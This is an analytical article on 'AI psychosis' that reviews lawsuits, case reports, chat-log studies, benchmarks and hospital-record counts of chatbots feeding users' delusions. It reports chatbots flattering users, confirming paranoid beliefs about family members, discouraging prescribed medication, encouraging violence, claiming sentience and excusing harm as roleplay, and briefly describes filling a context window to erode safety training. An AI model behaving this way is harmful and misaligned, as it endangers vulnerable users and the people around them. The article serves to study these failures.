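Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Representatives of both estates have sued OpenAI, and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes their allegations. Soelberg's estate says ChatGPT told him that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. ChatGPT also allegedly told him that his mother was spying on him and had already tried to kill him. His mother's estate says ChatGPT convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose".

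*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) quotes several of the exchanges that have reached the press. Soelberg asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. ChatGPT praised his eye, agreed that the receipt needed a full analysis, and claimed to find references in it to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. On another occasion, his mother was angry after he switched off a printer they shared, and ChatGPT reportedly called her reaction "disproportionate and aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset".

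The exchange about the printer is especially troubling because ChatGPT was interpreting the behaviour of a real person, the user's mother, who lived with him. Most people would be annoyed if someone switched off their printer. Once ChatGPT had treated her annoyance as evidence of guilt, it's hard to see what she could have done to look innocent. She also couldn't correct what it told her son, and she would be left out of any count that covered only harm to users.

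The complaint on behalf of Soelberg's estate says ChatGPT created a delusional world he was "more than ready to believe". It also says the deaths would not have happened without his relationship with the chatbot. Both can be true, because a man who is ready to believe something may not act on it until somebody confirms it. But to prove that the deaths depended on the chatbot, the lawyers would have to show what he believed before he confided in it. The complaint mentions a divorce in 2018 and a struggle with alcohol, but the published excerpts don't show when he first suspected his mother.

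OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the estate's suit because of the parallel case in state court, and the judge refused in April 2026. The request was procedural, so it doesn't show how OpenAI would answer the allegations about what ChatGPT wrote.

### The four roles

Torous thinks doctors should ask what the chatbot did, rather than whether a case is "AI psychosis". With Matthew Flathers, a software engineer, and Spencer Roux, who has lived with schizophrenia, he proposed four roles a chatbot might play in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026.

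- As a catalyst, the chatbot sets off new symptoms in someone who was previously healthy.
- As an amplifier, it makes existing psychiatric symptoms worse. Torous gives the example of a patient who is managing an illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them awake all night.
- As a co-author, it helps to develop a harmful story, which may include a plan. A British teenager broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, and court records showed that a chatbot had encouraged him.
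- As an object, it is what the delusion is about. The person may believe that the chatbot is conscious, divine or persecuting them.

A chatbot can play more than one of these roles in the same case. If the allegations are right, ChatGPT was a co-author of Soelberg's beliefs about his mother and also an object of his delusions, because he thought his love had given it a soul. It may also have been an amplifier, depending on how ill he already was. In Brooks's case, ChatGPT may have been a catalyst if he was healthy before. It also helped create the story in which he saved the world.

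The effect of taking the chatbot away would depend on which role it played. Torous describes a person who is developing schizophrenia and begins to think that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Without the chatbot, that person would probably develop schizophrenia anyway. The patient with the fake romance might sleep normally again and stay well. In a co-author case, the person might stay ill but never make a plan.

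Torous is comfortable saying that chatbots very rarely act as catalysts, and he warns that this role is hard to prove, especially from press reports. Serious harm isn't necessarily as rare, because a chatbot that worsens an existing illness or helps a sick person plan an attack can still be a contributing cause of what follows. The amplifier and co-author roles therefore matter as much as the catalyst role in judging the safety record, and Torous says they seem to be more common.

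### What have clinicians reported?

A case report has an advantage over a newspaper story, because its authors have usually examined the patient or at least seen the medical notes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, BMC Psychiatry, June 2026) is one of the most detailed, and describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken a large amount of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He then slept about five hours in total over six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o.

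He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. ChatGPT wrote that he had a "billion-pound brain" and might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". When he asked what mania was, it treated his worry about being ill as a reason to think he was well, replying that people with mania usually lack insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care.

In the emergency department, doctors prescribed him olanzapine, an antipsychotic. He refused it after ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it, and told the doctors that a chatbot's advice had influenced his decision. They detained him under the Mental Health Act, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT".

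Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. They note that lack of sleep, debt and a bereavement could also have contributed. They report that ChatGPT gave the patient sensible advice, telling him to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. They acknowledge that he may have asked for a more flattering style in another chat that they haven't seen.

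The evidence that ChatGPT interfered with his treatment looks stronger than the evidence that it made him ill, since he cited its advice himself, but it isn't conclusive. He may have been reluctant to take olanzapine whatever ChatGPT said. He accepted it on admission to the ward, but some weeks later, while his chatbot use was restricted, he stopped taking it against medical advice and went on to recover without it.

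In the earlier case in *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), the chatbot's role is closer to that of a catalyst. The patient, a medical professional, came to believe that she was communicating with a dead relative through ChatGPT. She had never been psychotic before, but she had a mood disorder, was taking prescribed stimulants and had been short of sleep. After treatment she stopped her antipsychotic medication, went back to the chatbot and relapsed. Stopping an antipsychotic can bring on a relapse by itself, so the case doesn't show whether returning to the chatbot contributed.

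Shah and Morrin mention another published case, in which a man developed psychosis after swallowing bromide, reportedly at a chatbot's suggestion. Bromide is poisonous, so this was bad medical advice with a psychiatric result, not a delusion that grew because a chatbot agreed with it. Calling the case "AI psychosis" would hide that difference.

Reviews of larger numbers of cases mostly draw on journalism. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) examined about 15 cases and found three recurring themes: spiritual or messianic revelation, belief in a conscious or godlike AI, and romantic attachment. Use often began with practical tasks and escalated. The review concludes that current evidence shows chatbots reinforcing delusions rather than causing schizophrenia in people who would not otherwise have had it. Tong and colleagues later found similar themes, but they took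 their cases from a list Morrin's group had compiled from the press, so the agreement adds little independent evidence.

### What do the transcripts show?

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from chats between 19 delusional users and chatbots. Futurism publicised it in March 2026 in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026), though the study is huge only in its number of messages.

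Some of the users answered a survey that the researchers advertised to people a chatbot might have harmed. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who report emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred some users, and several had already appeared in prominent news stories. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so the sample can't show how often heavy users become deluded.

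Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. The codes cover flattery and agreement, romance and friendship, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to every message. To check its coding, the researchers coded 560 messages by hand, and the model agreed with their majority view 77.9% of the time. They also read every message the model had marked as suicidal or violent, and rejected the label for 12 of the 81 marked suicidal and 51 of the 133 marked violent.

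| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Chatbot messages showing sycophancy | More than 70% |
| Chatbot messages giving the user or the conversation grand significance | 37.5% |
| Chatbot messages claiming or implying sentience | 21.2% |
| Replies discouraging self-harm or pointing to help, after a suicidal message | 56.4% |
| Replies encouraging or enabling self-harm, after a suicidal message | 9.9% |
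| Replies discouraging violence, after a violent message | 16.7% |
| Replies encouraging or enabling violence, after a violent message | 33.3% |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It puts sycophancy at more than 80% in one place, and encouragement of violence at 17% in another. The 17% may be a mistake, since it nearly matches the figure for discouraging violence, and the summary by Moore and colleagues on the project's website puts encouragement at 33.3%.

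The figure for sycophancy is less alarming than it sounds, because the category includes restating what the user had just said. The chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages, and good listeners do it too. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much less sycophantic a chatbot is with someone who is well. The figure for grand significance is better evidence of a problem, because it's difficult to think of an ordinary use in which more than a third of a chatbot's messages should tell the user that they or their ideas are very important.

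The results on self-harm and violence come from a small number of messages. The users sent 69 messages with suicidal thoughts and 82 with violent ones, so 9.9% is about seven cases and 33.3% is about 27. Still, the researchers read those messages themselves, and the meaning of some of the replies is clear. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and, if he still wanted to burn them, do it with her beside him. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

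Conversations also tended to last more than twice as long after either side had expressed romantic interest. That is a correlation, and people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to talk about love. Summarizing the overall finding, Moore told Dupré that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

### Haven't people always had delusions about technology?

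People had delusions about technology long before chatbots. In 1919 a psychiatric paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in one version through invisible wires attached to the bed. Later patients received messages from the radio or television, or thought that satellites were tracking them. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, argue that delusions about chatbots are a familiar illness in which only the subject matter is new. If they are right, some of the people now in the news would have become ill anyway, with delusions about something else.

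The usual reply is that a radio can't respond to its listener. Torous says he can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, because television only works in one direction, but he can't say that about a chatbot. Augustin and colleagues distinguish delusions about a technology from delusions that a person builds through conversation with it. They offer this as a working hypothesis and leave open whether chatbots involve a new mechanism or a stronger form of an old one.

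Carlbring and Andersson accept much of this reply. They write that interactivity may change the risk, and that current chatbots often go along with delusions, which clinicians are taught not to do. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether to call the phenomenon new. That question matters for diagnosis but much less for the safety record, because a chatbot that worsens a known illness still does harm.

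When Soelberg asked ChatGPT to find secret messages in a receipt, it supplied them. A patient in 1960 might also have found secret messages in a receipt, but he would have had to work them out alone, and anyone he showed it to would probably have disagreed.

Chatbots also differ in how they respond to delusions. After recovering, Shah and Morrin's patient wrote that he had put the same prompt into a different language model, which had suggested that he see a doctor. This wasn't a strict test, since the other model may not have had the long earlier conversation as context. But the result fits with Brooks's experience of Gemini, and it suggests that whether a chatbot agrees with a delusion depends partly on how its developer built it.

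## Why would a chatbot make a crisis worse?

Clinicians and engineers have proposed several ways an ordinary chatbot could feed delusions or despair without being designed to, but the evidence for them is uneven. Of the 119 articles that Diel and colleagues reviewed, only seven dealt mainly with AI psychosis, and the reviewers describe that group as heavily conceptual. Researchers have done better at testing what chatbots write than how it affects the people who read it.

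### Does training reward agreement?

Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples of good answers. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several signals, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among them. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings will increasingly agree with users unless another signal counteracts this.

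*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two earlier experiments on how models behave when a user argues with them. In SycEval, the models gave in and adopted a wrong answer in about 15% of cases. In SYCON, models tuned to follow instructions were more sycophantic, while larger models were less so. The instruction-tuning result fits the idea that the later stages of training cause sycophancy, though instruction tuning involves more than training on approval ratings.

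The idea that an agreeable model can lead a user into delusion is still conjecture. Tong and colleagues propose a feedback loop between flattery and a lonely or anxious user's emotions, but they present it as a hypothesis for others to test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o intended to be more intuitive and helpful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, including an extra reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but in the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

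The update generally did well on OpenAI's tests, including standard sets of questions on areas such as maths, coding and personality. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. None of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it.

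Some of the experts who chat with each model before release said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the A/B test had reacted well, and later admitted this was "the wrong call". The test was a poor way to catch this fault because people in a short trial will like a model that is too eager to please, so the fault probably raised its score.

Users soon complained about the flattery, and some replies could have caused harm. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT gave it. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

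On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time. A few days later, it added that it hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

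This is fairly good evidence that training choices can make a model more sycophantic, since the behaviour appeared with the update and stopped when OpenAI rolled the update back. It doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because the update combined several changes.

The update was live for only a few days, so it also explains less about the known cases than its fame suggests. Adam Raine died two weeks before its release. Allan Brooks's three weeks of mathematics and Alice Carrier's last conversations took place on other versions of ChatGPT, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

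The episode gives mixed support to the claim that faults are caught early. OpenAI noticed this one and reversed it within days, but it had annoyed many people at once, and they complained. A man whose chatbot agrees that his mother is spying on him is unlikely to complain, and may well give the response a thumbs-up.

### How does agreement add up?

In an invented example, Nora starts to think that the pedestrian crossing near her flat changes sooner when she hums. After it happens twice in a week, she tells a chatbot, which calls it a charming observation and suggests she keep notes. A few days later she reports four more successes. She hasn't written down the failures, and the chatbot doesn't ask about them. It tells her that four out of four is a striking pattern and that the pitch may matter. When she wonders whether she is imagining it, the chatbot says that people who imagine things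 seldom stop to ask. Her sister laughs at the idea, and the chatbot says that people often laugh at what they haven't tested.

None of these replies is outrageous alone, but each one builds on the last as if it were settled. The second adds an idea about pitch that Nora hadn't had. The third turns her doubt into a reason for confidence, much as ChatGPT did when Shah and Morrin's patient asked about mania. The fourth discounts the opinion of the only other person she has told. If the chatbot had first asked how often she hummed and the light stayed red, she might have dropped the belief within the week.

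A chatbot's agreement could quickly make someone too confident in an idea. Suppose Nora initially thinks she has a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. She assumes that the chatbot, like a well-informed listener, is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. By Bayes' rule, each agreement then doubles her odds, so after four they are 16 to 9, or 64%. Her mistake is the assumption, because a chatbot that agrees with everything is just as likely to agree with a false idea as with a true one. Its agreement is therefore not evidence, and her odds should still be 1 to 9.

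It is conjecture that people treat a chatbot's replies as fresh evidence in this way, but there is observational evidence that the chatbot follows the user's lead. In the real chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

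### Why do long conversations weaken safeguards?

OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the company said, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages.

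The likely explanation is that a model bases each reply on the conversation so far and picks up patterns from it. It can use only as much text as fits in its context window. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, note that the original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words. GPT-4o's window was more than 30 times as large, enough for a novel. If a chatbot has kept agreeing throughout a long conversation, its earlier replies therefore serve as examples for the next one. People who try to break a model's safety rules deliberately fill the window with examples of the behaviour they want, and a person in crisis may do much the same without meaning to.

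Nicholls and colleagues tested the idea experimentally, though only on chatbots. In a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5, one researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The team then sent five models the same 12 worrying messages, including one about a plan to stop psychiatric medication. Each model received the messages with none of the earlier conversation, after its first 50 turns, and after all of it. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety.

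GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 1.50 and then 2.12. When asked about consciousness at the start, it denied having any, but after the full conversation it called itself "an emergent mind". The model tested was the original GPT-4o from May 2024, so the weakness existed long before the April 2025 update.

A long conversation doesn't have to weaken a model's safeguards. Two other models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant, became safer as the conversation grew. They often used the relationship with Lee to help him, and took responsibility for earlier mistakes even though another model had made them.

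*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of real users' chats to newer models. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% when the researchers included another 350 earlier messages. Part of the increase could come from the models copying the original chatbot's replies, so the researchers also estimated the effect of length separately. Every 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

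They found a rise in delusional replies even in GPT-5.4, a later relative of the model that became safer with Lee. The conversations may explain the difference. Lee's beliefs become so obviously delusional that each extra turn gives a careful model more reason to step in, whereas a real user may mix a strange idea with questions about work and dinner. Nicholls and colleagues also collected only one reply to most of their test messages, so their result for any single model is less reliable than the general pattern.

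### Memory, personas and fiction

Chatbots used to start each conversation from nothing, so a user could end a bad one by closing it. Memory features now carry details from one conversation to another. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. One user in the logs collected by Moore and colleagues carried details over manually, asking the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality and then pasting it into one new conversation after another. *DelusionEval* left memory features out, so its results can't show how much those features matter.

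The evidence on personas is better because Nicholls and colleagues could run a test. In the conversation with Lee, GPT-5 had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. When GPT-4o received the transcript, it continued the role, even though it had written none of Anima's messages.

Fiction makes refusals harder to get right, because people legitimately ask chatbots for stories. A message about a malevolent figure in the mirror could be the start of a ghost story or a symptom of delusion. Grok 4.1 Fast, made by xAI, tended to treat such messages as invitations to write fiction together. With no earlier conversation, it agreed that the mirror was haunted and told the user to drive an iron nail through it while reciting a psalm backwards. Adam Raine told ChatGPT that his questions were for a character, and it answered them.

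Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues read examples of this reasoning from Qwen3.5 and found that it often justified harmful replies as roleplay, metaphor or creative writing. In one case, the model wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but was "alive" within the story through the user's love. This evidence is observational, and a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to what produced its answer.

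### Sleep and other people

A chatbot answers a strange message at once, even at three in the morning, when a friend would probably be asleep. The friend might also be worried when they read it. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* suggests that long, solitary, sleepless use makes it easier to drift away from what other people take to be real. Isolation could then make things worse because, as Tong and colleagues point out, an isolated person hears fewer ordinary explanations for odd experiences.

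The case against the chatbot is weakest on sleep loss and loneliness, because mania itself keeps people awake and lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot. But a chatbot can still respond badly to someone who is short of sleep. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. It said ChatGPT might treat this as play and subtly reinforce the belief.

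Developers also have a commercial reason to want people to come back. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company doesn't aim to hold users' attention but does check whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. That measure doesn't distinguish people who return every day because ChatGPT is useful from people who can't stop using it. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described time with real people as competition for ChatGPT. Neither document shows that OpenAI trained its models to isolate anyone.

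### How do chatbots respond in tests?

One of the first benchmarks was psychosis-bench, which Au Yeung and colleagues published in September 2025. A clinician wrote 16 conversations of 12 turns each, in which a user moves from loneliness or curiosity to a delusion and then to a dangerous plan. Half of the conversations state the delusion and the plan openly, and the rest disguise them as innocent requests. The researchers tested eight models on all 16 conversations and had another model, GPT-4o mini, score the replies.

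The models offered a safety intervention, such as advice to seek help, in about 37% of the turns where one was called for. They never offered one in 51 of the 128 conversations. They did worse when the user disguised the danger. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, averaging 4.56 interventions out of a possible 6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, averaging 0.69. GPT-5 averaged 3.75 and GPT-4o averaged 1.75.

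The researchers also report an average score of 0.91 for confirming delusions, which they call a strong tendency to perpetuate them. That reading is a little severe. On their scale, 0 means challenging the delusion, 1 means continuing the conversation without challenging or endorsing it, and 2 means endorsing it. The scores varied widely, so the average combines many good replies with many terrible ones.

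*Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared matched conversations in which a simulated user became more and more distressed, with or without delusional beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often when the user was deluded, while three smaller models intervened significantly less. All six detected distress about equally well in both settings, so a failure to notice it doesn't explain why the smaller models intervened less. Although Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened more often when the user was deluded, it was also more dismissive of users than GPT-5.5 was.

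*DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, is the most realistic of these tests because the user messages come from 18 real people who reported delusions and psychological harm. Moore and colleagues took 589 excerpts from their chats, most of them about 20 messages long. After each user message, they gave the conversation so far to a new model and collected its reply. GPT-5.1 then judged the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour. Their "delusional" category includes endorsing a false belief and claiming to be sentient.

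| Replies from | Delusional | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | About 21% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | About 21% |

The top row exaggerates the improvement because the researchers chose those excerpts for their bad replies. Almost any new set of replies would look better, even one from the same model. The fairer comparison is between GPT-5.4 and a new run of GPT-4o. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies was more than two-thirds lower. GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original chats.

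But newer models weren't always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Claude Opus 4.7 gave romantic or similarly intimate replies more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% versus 13.6%). The non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 still gave delusional replies about 70% of the time and replies that facilitated harm 11.6% of the time.

OpenAI's own figures are more favorable. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) claimed that OpenAI had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%, and The Decoder reported the company's claim of more than 95% reliability in long, difficult conversations. OpenAI used its own tests and its own definition of a good answer, so these results don't directly contradict the independent ones.

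### What can't simulated users show?

In psychosis-bench, the user is scripted to become more deluded whatever the chatbot writes. The test can therefore show that a chatbot gives a bad reply to a deluded person, but not that its earlier replies made the person deluded. *DelusionEval* has a milder form of the same problem. It uses messages from real users, but those messages are fixed, and a user who had received a better answer might have written something different next.

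Other researchers have a language model play the user, so that the user can at least react. *AI Psychosis* (2026) based its simulated users on real people's Reddit posts because those people's chats with AI weren't available. A simulated user may sound like the person, but it can't lose sleep or call a family member. Nicholls and colleagues doubt that a language model can authentically play someone in crisis, particularly over a long conversation. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's testing, which now also includes simulated extended mental-health conversations.

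Chatbots' responses are also hard to test. Most researchers test a model through the API, the connection programmers use, where it can behave differently than in the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the API and the app in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Its human raters found some replies hard to grade, and one noted that GPT-5 had redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in a single sentence. Nicholls and colleagues cite research in which automated judges overrated replies and missed failures that human experts caught.

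Experiments with real people would be stronger evidence, and a few exist. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* cites a 2026 Science paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues for the finding that popular models validate users 50% more than other people do. That paper's title makes a larger claim, that sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence". In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues whose title similarly concludes that sycophantic AI makes human interaction "feel more effortful and less satisfying over time". If these findings hold up, they support the idea that a flattering chatbot can draw people away from one another. They don't show that it can make someone delusional, and ethics boards are unlikely to approve a trial that tries to cause delusions.

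## How common are these harms?

The tests measure how often chatbots reply badly to people in trouble, but not how many people come to harm. Researchers in Denmark and, separately, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee have searched hospital records for people who were harmed. OpenAI has published estimates based on its users' conversations, and journalists, campaigners and state officials have collected cases. These sources count different things, so their figures can't be added together.

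### The Danish records

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services, which cover about 1.4 million residents. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes their method. Between September 2022 and June 2025, staff wrote more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients. The researchers searched these notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, which they got by asking ChatGPT how people usually misspell its name. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

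They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 of the 126 patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 cases. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five patients had used a chatbot to fixate on calories, which worsened an eating disorder. A few others had mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The 38 patients make up 0.07% of the 54,000, and the 11 with worsened delusions 0.02%.

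In the preprint *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, the researchers say only that they looked for reports "compatible with" harm. The patients might have got worse anyway. The six cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm include patients who had asked a chatbot about self-harm, which doesn't by itself show that the answers made them worse.

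The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or finding company. Another 20 had used them for practical tasks. The 32 cases cover all of these constructive uses, but *Chatbots are 'constantly validating everything' even when you're suicidal* (Gioino, 2026) describes them as "only 32 documented cases" of relieved loneliness among nearly 54,000 patients. The 38 harmed patients came from the same group, so harms were recorded about as often as constructive uses.

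That doesn't mean harm and benefit balance out, since a psychiatrist has more reason to record that a chatbot encouraged a delusion than that it helped someone plan their week. The psychiatrist Thomas Insel told Gioino that nobody knows to what extent chatbots have been "remarkably helpful to a lot of people". Anyone who cites benefits to defend the claim that harm is rare also needs an estimate of how many people chatbots have helped.

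### The Vanderbilt records

Zachary Bergson and colleagues published the American study in JAMA Psychiatry on 7 October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians at Vanderbilt had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI and checked medical records to count them. The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reports that the researchers searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and excluded patients whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis.

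That left 73 patients. Three raters read the patients' notes and put 28 patients in an "AI psychosis" group, meaning the raters linked the psychosis to chatbot use. Another 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had used it. Vanderbilt gave mental health care to 215,712 patients between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, so the "AI psychosis" group is 0.013% of them.

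Separating out the patients with no recorded chatbot use was sensible, because a person can believe that an AI is controlling them without ever having used a chatbot. Including these patients would have doubled the total. But some of them may have used a chatbot without anyone recording it, so the true number could be higher than 28.

The raters also applied the four roles that Torous and his colleagues proposed. According to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), the chatbot was an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in one. This fits Torous's view that chatbots rarely set off psychosis in healthy people. But nobody has clinically validated the rating system, and the raters worked from doctors' notes, which may seldom show whether the patient or the chatbot first came up with an idea. The study could easily have missed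 co-author cases as a result.

Seventeen of the 28 patients, or 61%, were in their first episode of psychosis. The share was 29% among those with delusions about AI but no recorded use, and 18% among the neutral users. The difference is real, but these figures don't give a first-episode patient's risk of AI psychosis, which would require knowing how many first-episode patients Vanderbilt treated.

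Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are vulnerable to chatbots because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Another explanation may be that first-episode patients tend to be young, so more of them probably use chatbots, and that a doctor is likely to take a fuller history from a new patient. The raters judged the chatbot to be a catalyst in only three cases, so in at least 14 of the 17 first episodes they didn't think it had started the illness.

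Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The months after the release made up about 57% of the study period, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. A more sycophantic model, growth in chatbot use, or doctors' growing awareness of the problem could explain the excess. The date of a record also doesn't show which model the patient used, and the search term "ChatGPT" matched in only about 15 of the 28 cases.

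### Do the two studies agree?

The Danish figure for harm, 0.07% of patients, is about five times Vanderbilt's 0.013%, but it includes eating disorders, suicidal thoughts and other problems that the Vanderbilt researchers left out. A fairer comparison is between the 11 Danish patients with worsened delusions (0.020%, or about 1 in 4,900) and the 28 Vanderbilt patients (0.013%, or about 1 in 7,700).

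Both counts are small enough for chance to matter. If each case is a rare event independent of the others, the 95% interval around Vanderbilt's count of 28 runs from about 19 to 40, meaning that a hospital averaging anywhere in that range over the same length of time could see 28 by chance. As a share of Vanderbilt's patients, the interval is 0.009% to 0.019%. The same calculation for the 11 Danish cases gives 0.010% to 0.036%, so the two ranges overlap. If the two services had the same underlying rate, about 8 of the 39 cases would be expected to be Danish, and the actual 11 is well within what chance would produce.

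The intervals account only for chance, not for cases that doctors missed or misjudged. Some of the agreement may be coincidental. The Danish patients were treated by a psychiatric service, so they were probably more seriously ill on average than the Vanderbilt group, which included everyone who received mental health care there. That would raise the Danish figure. The Vanderbilt records run ten months later, into a period of heavier chatbot use, and the researchers there searched for a broader set of words, both of which would raise the Vanderbilt figure. Still, it's reassuring that separate teams in two countries both found one or two recorded cases per 10,000 patients.

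### Why is neither figure a risk per chatbot user?

Many of the patients in the denominators may never have used a chatbot, and calculating the risk for those who did requires knowing how many there were. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that estimates of how many psychiatric patients use chatbots for their mental health are largely absent. If a quarter of the Danish patients had done so, which is about the low end of what surveys of other people have found, the 11 cases would be 0.08% of users, four times the published share, and if half had, they would be 0.04%.

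Applying the hospital figures to the general public would be just as wrong. Multiplying Vanderbilt's 0.013% by 800 million ChatGPT users gives about 100,000 cases, but psychiatric patients are much more prone to psychosis than other people. On the other hand, the hospital figures leave out anyone who became deluded and never saw a psychiatrist. These errors have opposite effects on the estimate, but nobody knows how large they are, so they may not cancel out.

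### What do the records miss, and what might they exaggerate?

Doctors in the Danish service don't routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the researchers could find only patients who happened to mention one and whose doctor wrote it down. They also searched for only two terms, so they would have missed a note that named only Gemini or Character.AI. Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that "we are only seeing the tip of the iceberg". He is very likely right that his team missed cases, but the study can't show how many.

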